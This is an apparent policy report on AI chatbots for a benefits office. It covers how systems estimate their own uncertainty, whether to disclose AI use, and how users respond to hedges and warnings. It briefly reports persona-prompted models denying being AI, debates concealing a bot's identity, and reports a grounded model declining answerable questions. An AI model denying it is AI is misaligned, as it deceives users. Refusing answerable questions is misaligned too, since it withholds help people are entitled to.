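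The choice of sources is a trade-off between coverage and trust. An agency that limits its system to vetted pages can vouch for the sources, but the system will leave many questions unanswered. If the system can search the whole web, it will answer almost every question, but sometimes from sources the agency would never have chosen. The archive in this study was an extreme case because it was 13 years old and the debate had since changed. A benefits office with up-to-date pages on its own rules should lose far less coverage.

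Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 87 per cent of those from the archive fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 72 per cent of those from the web. The two sets were about equally accurate. The comparison is rough because the archive may have covered the easier questions.

A citizen could not have spotted the weak sources from the writing, because web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read, how well they kept to the topic or how often they contained invented material. A list of links below an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer deserves trust. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem in a separate experiment, where a list of preferred sites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12 to 21 per cent.

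An agency can use different methods for different questions. Its system could search the agency's own pages first and search the web only when those pages do not adequately answer the question. It would then tell the citizen that the answer comes from outside sources that nobody at the agency has checked. This warning would be specific to the answer, and the system could give it without estimating its confidence.

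### How a system can estimate its own doubt

Within the answers that a system does give, it needs some way to find the ones that are likely to be wrong. There are four common methods:

- **Stated confidence.** The developer has the model give a figure, say from 0 to 100, with each answer.
- **Token probabilities.** A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the token it picks had a low probability, the answer is more doubtful.
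- **Agreement.** Software counts how often the model's repeated answers to one question match.
- **Sufficiency of the evidence.** Before the model writes anything, a separate check decides whether the retrieved passages contain everything needed for a complete answer.

Recent studies have scored the first three methods by AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized open models on 17 question sets, mostly multiple choice. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested an even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet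 on 99 trivia questions.

| Test | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, mid-sized models (Del and colleagues) | 0.57 | – | 0.67 (8 answers) |
| Business questions, same models | 0.79 | – | 0.76 (8 answers) |
| Factual questions, small models (*The First Token Knows*) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B (*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*) | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |
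| Trivia, DeepSeek | 0.96 | – | – |
| Trivia, Claude Sonnet | 0.94 | – | – |

Small models are poor at stating their confidence. Gemma 3 4B gave almost every answer the highest confidence rating, although only 57 per cent were right. The two larger models did far better, but DeepSeek got about 91 per cent of its 99 questions right, so its score depends on how it rated roughly nine wrong answers. Trivia is also a favourable test, because a model has either learned who wrote a book or has not, while the answer to a benefits question may depend on an exception.

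The law result is the most worrying for a benefits office. Stated confidence had its lowest score of the 17 subjects in law, at 0.57, so a flag based on it would be hardly better than chance. Agreement worked better for law, but the model has to answer each question several times. Del and colleagues found that combining the two methods was usually best. Across the humanities subjects, the combination scored 0.75 with two answers per question, against 0.69 for stated confidence from a single answer. For law, it scored 0.65 with two answers and 0.68 with eight. The invented flag in the earlier example of 1,000 answers scored 0.75, which may be too optimistic for questions about entitlement. However, these are exam questions and the models had no pages to consult, so an agency would need to measure the figure on its own enquiries.

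All three methods can fail on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them using GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement had the strongest correlation with being right, but it was only 0.31, and with so few questions the differences between the methods could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got almost everything wrong. It produced a usable confidence figure for only three of them, and those figures averaged 92 per cent. The study concludes that none of the three methods is reliable enough to be used alone to decide when a system should abstain.

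Developers can improve the signals with further training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training a model to report its confidence more accurately raised the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions similar to the training material. The training also reduced calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, when the researchers combined stated confidence with agreement. An agency that rents its model may be unable to train it, and some suppliers do not reveal token probabilities, but the agency can still use stated confidence and agreement.

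All three methods could miss the error in Leanne's first reply, because a model that overlooks the work allowance can be both confident and consistent about the £330. Checking the evidence is more promising here. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that a passage can name the right people, places and events but lack the fact needed to answer the question. It judges sufficiency from the question and the passages, so the check does not depend on how confident the model is.

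Giving a model relevant but incomplete passages can be worse than giving it none. The paper cites a 2025 finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2 per cent with no passages to 66.1 per cent with insufficient ones. This may be partly because the model fills the gap from memory and the passages make its answer look well founded.

A strict instruction to use only the retrieved text can prevent this, but it can also make the model less accurate. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model under that instruction true passages on unrelated topics, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Those passages were obviously irrelevant, which made them easier to reject than a page on the right benefit that omits an exception. When the search missed the right passage, the model also declined questions it could answer from memory, such as which team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick had played for. With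 ordinary retrieved passages, it was about six points less accurate than with none. A benefits office should usually accept that loss, since a rate the model remembers may be years out of date.

For Leanne, a good check would need to cover her message as well as the pages. If the search returned the page on the work allowance, the check could detect that she has not said whether she has children, so the system could ask her. If the search missed that page, the check might accept the 55p rule as sufficient. The system could also misread the pages after she replied, so the agency would still need one of the other three methods to catch some of those errors.

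## Surveys and experiments on telling people they are dealing with AI

Researchers have found that when people learn they are dealing with AI, some trust the answer less, some avoid the service, and some carry on as before because they already knew. Most of the experiments used shoppers, online workers or survey volunteers, who had less at stake than Leanne.

### What people want to know

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that runs policy experiments, tested how people responded to chatbots it had put on government web pages. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) gives results for 5,019 UK adults, who used the pages to answer questions about two problems. One problem was a child's constipation, and the other was a landlord who wanted 35 per cent more rent three months into a one-year tenancy. The first question about the rent was "Does your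 landlord need your agreement to put the rent up now?"

BIT randomly assigned people to a page without a chatbot or to one of four versions of the page with a chatbot. The "transparent" version opened with a message about how the chatbot worked and the limits of AI advice.

| Version | People | Found the information trustworthy | Confident in their own answers | Wanted government to use AI for such problems |
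|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,090 | 92% | 78% | 63% |
| Small chatbot in the corner | 1,026 | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| The same with a cartoon character | 1,014 | 92% | 77% | 72% |
| Whole-page chatbot | 975 | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| Whole-page "transparent" chatbot | 914 | 89% | 75% | 77% |

The extra message made almost no difference. BIT also asked, "To what extent do you agree that AI is trustworthy?" In both whole-page groups, 59 per cent agreed, compared with 46 per cent of people without a chatbot. BIT's later article gives figures of 63 per cent for people with a chatbot and 56 per cent for those without. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points between the two whole-page versions.

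The warning may have left trust unchanged because nobody read it, so this result does not establish that agencies can be candid without losing trust. Because the chatbots' answers were accurate, the trial also could not show whether the warning helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

People's views depended heavily on the service. Some 62 per cent thought AI should not be used in emergencies, compared with 50 per cent for legal matters and 28 per cent for requests to the council.

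National and international surveys tend to measure acceptance of AI, which can't settle what to disclose. Someone can welcome AI in public services and still want to be told about it, or dislike it and not care about the notice. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 57 per cent of people had never used a government chatbot, according to IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust*. A quarter of those who had used one were unwilling, or only slightly willing, to try again. For *What the UK Thinks About AI*, the Tony Blair Institute surveyed 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025 to find out how the government could improve attitudes to AI.

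Interviews show more directly what people want. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the chatbot of Atlanta's 311 service, which takes non-emergency requests about problems such as potholes and rubbish. They interviewed 16 people for about an hour each and analysed 144 comments from the city's user survey. One interviewee was happy for the chatbot to stay machine-like: "I appreciate that it's a computer. I like to keep the difference."

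When these users complained about a lack of transparency, they meant that they couldn't find out which department had their request, how far the work had got or when it would finish. The chatbot showed only whether a request was open or closed, and a city official told the researchers that the system closed requests automatically at a deadline even if nobody had dealt with them. Every interviewee also had trouble with the chatbot's question "In which city?" They typed "Atlanta", meaning the metropolitan area of 140 municipalities, but the question referred to the one city government that the chatbot served.

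Labeling the chatbot "AI" would fix none of these failures of role disclosure. The chatbot matched keywords rather than using a language model, so some complaints about its clumsiness are out of date. The complaints about closed cases still apply because they concern the office behind the chat. Most interviewees were interested in civic affairs, and 11 of the 16 had used 311 more than five times, so they may have cared more about procedure than the average resident does.

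### A human name with a plain notice

About 100 Norwegian municipalities use a chatbot called Kommune-Kari, which has a woman's name and a cartoon face. Its welcome message identifies it as a chatbot. Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen interviewed 16 citizens for *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots* (2023). All of them found it clear that they were dealing with a machine, and most thought the name and face pleasant or irrelevant.

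The researchers also interviewed 18 municipal officials. The officials thought most users understood that they were dealing with a chatbot, but said some wrote long messages as if to a person and got irritated when the chatbot could not process them. One official had seen this more often in the early days.

Across 2,663 conversations, only 5 per cent of users wrote in the style of human conversation, with greetings and pronouns. Half of the opening messages had 19 characters or fewer. Følstad and colleagues took this as a sign that people did not think the chatbot Kari was human, but the evidence is weak because the welcome message asked for short questions. The interviews are stronger evidence, although everyone interviewed had been asked to try the chatbot at least twice beforehand.

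Kari also gave prewritten replies with buttons and links, which probably made it obvious that it was automated. A language model that can follow a rambling message and reply conversationally doesn't give people that clue. The persona tests also found that a prompt that gives a model a human character can make it deny being AI when asked. A friendly name seems fairly harmless when fixed text beside it states what the system is, but the Norwegian study can't show that it would be harmless without that text.

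Short messages can also leave out facts that a benefits office needs. If Leanne assumes that a chatbot works best with keywords, she may type "job affect UC" and not mention her child. A notice that invites people to describe their situation could prevent this.

### Two experiments from 2019

The strongest evidence that disclosure puts people off predates ChatGPT. In a field experiment for *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

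Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 per cent. These figures imply that a chatbot that disclosed at the start sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203). Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, kept the calls short, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure had a smaller effect when customers had experience of AI or when the chatbot disclosed late.

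This study used a real company and real purchases, which most studies in this area do not. But the company called customers who had not asked to be contacted, so the announcement gave them an easy reason to hang up. Leanne, by contrast, opens the chat because she has a question. A customer who doesn't buy is also not obviously worse off, whereas a claimant who abandons a correct answer about her benefit is.

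The other experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which trust has a measurable payoff. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, 2019) had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds with one partner. Half had a human partner and half had a bot that learned how to play as it went. In each half, the researchers told some players the truth about whether their partner was human and told the others the opposite.

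This design separates what a partner does from what people believe it to be. People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with real bots and 41 per cent with real humans. But people who believed they were playing a bot, rightly or wrongly, cooperated less. For real bots, the difference was about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. It was absent in the first round, appeared by the second and persisted, even though the bots kept behaving cooperatively.

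In this experiment, distrust probably hurt the players who felt it. Players who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 in games against bots. This is the clearest case of under-reliance among the disclosure experiments, but the game is abstract and the partner gives no factual answers that could be wrong.

### When people already know

By 2026, most people who open a chat window seem to expect AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In the group that saw no label, 98 per cent correctly answered that they had talked with an AI chatbot, compared with 99 per cent in the groups that saw one. The labels could therefore add little to what people already knew.

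In the same experiment, 150 of the 509 people in the group without a label said they had seen one. This is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether they saw a notice.

AI labels also seem to have little effect on how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and varied what they told them about its author. The message was about as persuasive with the AI label as without it.

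*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that telling people the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced persuasion, while telling them it was an AI did not. People apparently discounted what they heard once they knew its purpose. An enquiry assistant should not be meant to persuade anyone, so the closest equivalent for a benefits office is telling people what the system is for, and in particular that it explains rules and cannot act on a claim.

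An identity notice is still useful in some settings. Survey volunteers typing into a chat box have a strong clue that they may be dealing with AI, while people who get a letter or a phone call have much less evidence. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested AI-written public health messages on 1,500 people. Readers did not suspect AI when the messages were of professional quality and carried no label. An agency deciding where a notice would add the most information should therefore focus on its letters and phone lines more than its chat window.

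### When an official admits to using AI

Letters are a different case because a person signs them. Suppose Leanne's adviser drafts a reply with AI, checks it and adds a line saying so. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on such disclosures. In every one, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), from the University of Arizona, describes research involving more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per cent when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 per cent after a similar disclosure. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable views of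 technology.

These experiments measured trust in a person or firm that hands work to AI, not trust in an AI system that identifies itself as AI. The results are often cited in arguments about chatbots, but they don't fully apply there. *The transparency dilemma* reports that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use goes beyond people's general dislike of algorithms.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), looked for the reasons. When people learn that someone used AI, they think that person is working in an unusual way, putting in less effort and showing less of their own judgement. A claimant could easily think an official had put in less effort and judgement. She wants to know that somebody read her case, and being told "I used AI to write this" can make her doubt that anyone did.

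Telling her what the official did would at least answer that concern, but it may not restore her trust. In the 2025 experiments, trust still fell when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. A medical study quoted in Glessmer (2025) similarly found that people trusted answers more when a doctor's name was attached, but answers labelled as coming from a doctor assisted by AI were not rated significantly better.

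The scenarios were mostly short descriptions of strangers, and an adviser whom Leanne has dealt with for a year might lose less trust than they did, or more. The experiments also do not show that people were wrong to trust less, since a grader who leaves everything to a machine may deserve less trust than one who reads the essays.

### What changes when the other side is the government

There is less research on public agencies, and most of it relies on people imagining a service. Aoki (2019), in *Do People Trust AI-Powered Chatbots or Human Administrators?*, set out to study enquiries to Japanese municipal offices. An online experiment published in 2020 found that people expected to trust a chatbot moderately less on parental support than on waste sorting. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, attribute this difference to parental support requiring judgement,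 while waste sorting is predictable.

It is sensible for people to trust AI answers about parental support less than answers about waste. Waste rules are the same for everyone on the street, but an answer about parental support depends on the family, and systems often fail to ask about the relevant facts. An agency that tried to raise trust equally across all subjects would undo a distinction that people draw roughly correctly.

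In the Japanese experiment, trust also rose slightly when the government gave a purpose that served citizens, such as quicker or more uniform replies. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a British survey experiment, similarly found that describing the benefits of AI in routine tasks raised trust in government compared with purely human management (estimated effect 0.36, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.43), though trust stayed moderate. Three other versions, which described the tensions that come with delegating tasks to AI, all lowered trust.

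An agency can thus raise trust by disclosing only the advantages of its AI. If it promises faster answers but leaves out that nobody can easily check them, trust will probably rise regardless of whether the answers are right.

*The decision-making by citizens* (2024) found that people were less likely to contact the government when AI would answer, especially AI that learns from data instead of following fixed rules. The subject, the channel and the image of the responder did little to reduce this reluctance. Young and highly educated people were the least willing to make contact, the reverse of the usual digital divide. They can presumably find the rules elsewhere, but people with no other source may miss a benefit if they stay away.

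Alishani and Homburg gave 1,058 people in Estonia short stories in which someone used a chatbot to renew a passport or get medical help. In only some versions, the chatbot explained its result in plain language. The explanation had no significant effect on whether people intended to use such a service. Intention was higher among people who thought the chatbot useful and among those who trusted technology in general. These are correlations, so making a chatbot more useful might not make people more likely to use it.

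The study measured people's willingness to use a service, not their ability to tell when it has misread their situation. The character in its story gets a correct answer about a passport, so there was no error to detect. The study therefore does not show that explanations are pointless.

People also differ in the style they prefer. In *Designing service blueprint for chatbots* (2025), 859 people in China chose between versions of a government chatbot with different features. They preferred a human-like style, formal official language, ways to recover from a failed exchange, and channels for feedback. The Atlanta interviewee who liked the difference between a computer and a person might have chosen differently. An agency can meet most of these preferences without concealing anything, since a chatbot can write warmly and still state that it is AI.

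### The argument for a later or softer notice

If disclosure drives people away from a service that would have helped them, one might argue for delaying the notice or wording it gently. EU and Californian law require the notice at the start, but a British department has more freedom. The argument deserves an answer because disclosure can do harm. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people who saw an AI label up front found the health message less credible and retained 17 per cent less of it. The messages had no obvious faults, so those readers lost useful information.

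A fall in average trust could mean that people rejected more wrong answers or more right ones, so it matters whether the lost trust was warranted. These experiments mostly measured the average. Luo and colleagues counted sales, and Schilke and Reimann asked about trust. Neither study recorded whether people became better at spotting errors.

The most useful exception comes from journalism. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers saw news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The articles covered politics or lifestyle, with light or heavy use of AI. The one-line disclosure led readers to check sources more often without lowering their trust, which is close to what an agency would want. The detailed disclosure increased checking further but lowered trust. About two-thirds of the readers preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted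 details available on request.

A benefits office could do the same, with one plain sentence at the top of the chat and a link to more detail. That sentence would have to include whatever people need to know before they act, such as that mentioning a change of circumstances in the chat does not count as reporting it. Unlike people claiming benefits, the news readers had no money at stake.

Late disclosure looks worse once people's later reactions count. Luo and colleagues found that it reduced the fall in sales, but a sales team may never speak to the customer again. *The disclosure dilemma* measured what people thought of the source, and found that disclosing at the start preserved the institution's credibility, while revealing the use of AI afterwards made it seem much less trustworthy and open. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, too, people lost more trust when someone else exposed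 the use of AI than when those using it admitted it.

If trust were all that mattered, whether an agency should stay silent about using AI would depend on the chance of exposure. Let *d* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the larger loss if someone else reveals it, and *q* the chance of that happening. Silence loses *qe* on average, so it preserves more trust than disclosure only when *q* is below *d*/*e*. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24 (an invented figure), the chance of exposure must stay below two in three. A designer working alone might manage that. A government department would probably find it harder, because it publishes records of its systems, answers to journalists and legislators, and talks to thousands of people a day, any of whom might ask the chatbot what it is. Once one person finds out, everyone else who used the service can learn of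 it too.

The timing also matters because people make decisions during the conversation that the notice is meant to inform. If Leanne learns only at the end that she has been talking to AI, she may already have accepted the job, or told what she thought was an official about her new wages and assumed that this counted as reporting them.

Gentler wording has not worked well either. Schilke and Reimann's softer phrases did not prevent the fall in trust. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 further players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these players behaved like those who did not get this advice. Vaguer wording might reduce the effect by hiding the fact that people are dealing with AI. The Estonian study called its chatbots "virtual assistants" so that people would not answer from existing beliefs about AI. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a notice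 has to make people think of AI.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues go further than most in defending concealment, suggesting that it might be acceptable if people value the better results and accept being deceived to get them. They compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury's prejudices cannot affect its choice. But people cannot consent in each conversation, because asking them would reveal that they are dealing with a bot, so they would have to agree in advance to a general policy. The researchers themselves point out that blind auditions serve fairness as well as efficiency, while a hidden bot may conflict with respect and dignity.

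A public body would find it especially hard to get such an agreement, because citizens would have to give it through their legislature and those who objected could not take their claims elsewhere. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a right to know by default, at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A wrong answer about benefits can cause such harm.

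The better way to address unwarranted distrust is to give people reasons to trust correct answers, for instance by linking to the rule and keeping staff available. Experience with AI may also reduce distrust. The 2019 sales experiment found a smaller penalty among people who had used AI, and far more people have used it since. BIT found that people who were given a chatbot were more favourable to government AI afterwards, even if they never typed in it. However, Schilke and Reimann still found the penalty among frequent AI users in 2025, and the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether it will fade.

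An agency could test a longer notice in its own service while telling every user in the first message that the system is AI. A random half would also see two sentences on what the system cannot do. Afterwards the agency would ask each person whether the chat had reported a change to their claim, and compare how often people in each group followed right answers and questioned wrong ones. If 20 per cent of those who saw only the short notice wrongly believed that they had reported a change, and the longer notice cut this to 15 per cent, the trial would need about 900 people in each group, roughly the size of BIT's groups, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

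## Experiments on how people respond to expressed uncertainty

The experiments on identity disclosure mostly measured average trust. To test whether expressed doubt helps people reject wrong answers in particular, an experiment has to show them both right and wrong answers and record which ones they follow. Several experiments do this, mostly with medical, logic or trivia questions, and one tested benefits caseworkers.

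### How people judge answers that carry no warning

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the US estimated the probability that AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were right. Each person saw 40 answers, usually with the model's explanation. The researchers also extracted the model's own probability for each answer but did not show it to participants.

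People generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. Those who read the standard explanations had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they were a fairly useful measure of uncertainty that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agency that adds caveats to a reply should therefore check that the extra length doesn't itself make people trust the reply more.

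People judged the accuracy of an AI's answers better when the wording matched the model's own confidence. This result, which UC Irvine (2025) publicised when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept only the existing responses where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. People's own answers to the questions were no more accurate in that subset. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the AI, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the AI 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the AI on those questions.

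In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more general trust in the chatbot did better when its first answer was right and worse when that answer was wrong.

### Benefits caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

The most relevant trial for a benefits office concerns SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that chatbot quality varied between caseworkers.

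| Chatbot | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Even the low-quality chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the control group was not supposed to look anything up. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average gain of 40 per cent. This appears to be a relative increase, since accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, from 49 to 70 per cent.

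Individual wrong suggestions did considerable harm that the average does not show. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group was right 38 per cent of the time, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The harm was greatest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly unaided. On these, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two-thirds.

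Caseworkers could not tell whether they had a good chatbot. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero, at 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and this did not vary significantly with quality, so they also rejected good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got about a third of the hard questions wrong.

No group in this trial saw a warning, a confidence score or a citation, so the trial measures the problem such signals would have to solve but does not test them. Gosciak and colleagues recommend trying them, but worry that warnings could make caseworkers distrust accurate suggestions as well. They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible.

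Community health workers in India showed similar over-reliance in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), accepting more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers even in the less ambiguous cases. They accepted 90 per cent from a version called ASHA-Friend-Bot, significantly more than from a neutral version. Giving an assistant a friendly persona may therefore make people less likely to heed an agency's warnings.

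The trials with caseworkers and health workers did not include people in Leanne's position. The closest study of claimants seems to be *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), which interviewed ten people about an AI assistant for SNAP. All had dealt with the programme in the previous two years and been rejected at least once. Nine had a degree, and on average they rated their digital literacy at 4 out of 5, so they were probably better able than most claimants to question a chatbot. Interviews also can't establish whether a caveat would have stopped them from acting on a wrong answer, which would require a randomised trial with claimants.

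### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of verbal hedges. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group got no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). In another, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

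| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The first-person hedge improved people's decisions. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. People without AI did best only because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than any agency should tolerate. When the AI was right, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for people without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0 and 64.7 per cent.

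An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw hedges. It gives the share of people's final answers that were right:

| Wording | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

These figures give a rough estimate of when a hedge improves users' accuracy. Let *p* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. The first-person hedge raises accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowers it by 3.0 on right ones, so it helps overall if 8.4*p* > 3.0(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 26 per cent. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 43 per cent. An assistant that was wrong 10 per cent of the time and hedged every answer would make its users less accurate, by about 2 points with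 the first-person wording and 9 with the impersonal one. If it hedged only a group of answers of which 40 per cent were wrong, as with the invented flag in the decision theory, the first-person hedge would help slightly but the impersonal one would not.

The estimate is imprecise, and it leaves out a possible benefit, which is that seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. People who saw first-person hedges were right 73.6 per cent of the time even on unhedged answers, compared with 63.9 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. That extra care is useful with an AI that is wrong half the time, but with a much more accurate one it could lead to a lot of unnecessary checking.

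First-person hedges also lowered people's stated intention to rely on the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the impersonal hedge did not reduce it. First-person wording did not make the AI seem more human, which should reassure agencies that have to make clear to citizens that they are dealing with an AI.

When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed doubt, more than half of the people who had seen hedges said it had trouble answering the question, for example because sources conflicted. A few were more cynical, including one who thought the system hedged to avoid responsibility for being wrong. That suspicion has some basis, because caveats affect an agency's liability.

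### Fixed warnings, highlighted words and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other ways of making people think before they follow an AI. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice that was as likely to be bad as good, and then answered again. A control group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a fixed disclaimer, with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the explanation.

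The results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, were:

| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding mostly made people more cautious. They followed less bad advice but also, it seems, less good advice, although the latter drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, and this evidence is fragile because it rests on two questions and one of many comparisons (*p* = 0.04). The disclaimer did not improve the ratio in the bean task, and none of the three methods significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

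The disclaimer was also more specific than "AI can make mistakes". It told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, "as I may not have complete information about your context". In a benefits enquiry, that missing context is the most likely fault. The trial doesn't show that a vaguer warning would have worked as well.

Highlighting may have failed because it marks words to which the model gave a low probability, and a word can have a low probability because several others would have done equally well. In the first reply to Leanne, the £330 figure follows from simple arithmetic on £600, so it might have a high probability and go unmarked. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

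Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues expect this because hospital staff and others learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and they suggest showing a disclaimer only where errors are especially likely. They did not test the idea. Their participants saw the notice at most four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. A regular user of a benefits chat could see it hundreds of times, so the short trials probably overstate the effect of a permanent warning.

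### What longer explanations of risk do

If a one-line warning is too vague, an agency might explain the risks in more detail. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. The baseline group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", under sample health conversations. The other four groups first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and half of these groups also got an explanation of how the models produce such errors.

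| Notice | Trust in AI for health information | Confidence in deciding when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" only | 3.13 out of 5 | 3.97 out of 5 |
| Any set of risk cards | 2.73 | 3.85 (no significant difference) |
| Health risks instead of general ones | Significantly lower again | No significant difference |
| Added explanation of how models work | Slightly lower, not significant | No significant difference |

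The cards lowered trust without making people more certain about when to use AI. Similarly, many people commented that they should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. The cards also shifted preferences from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship.

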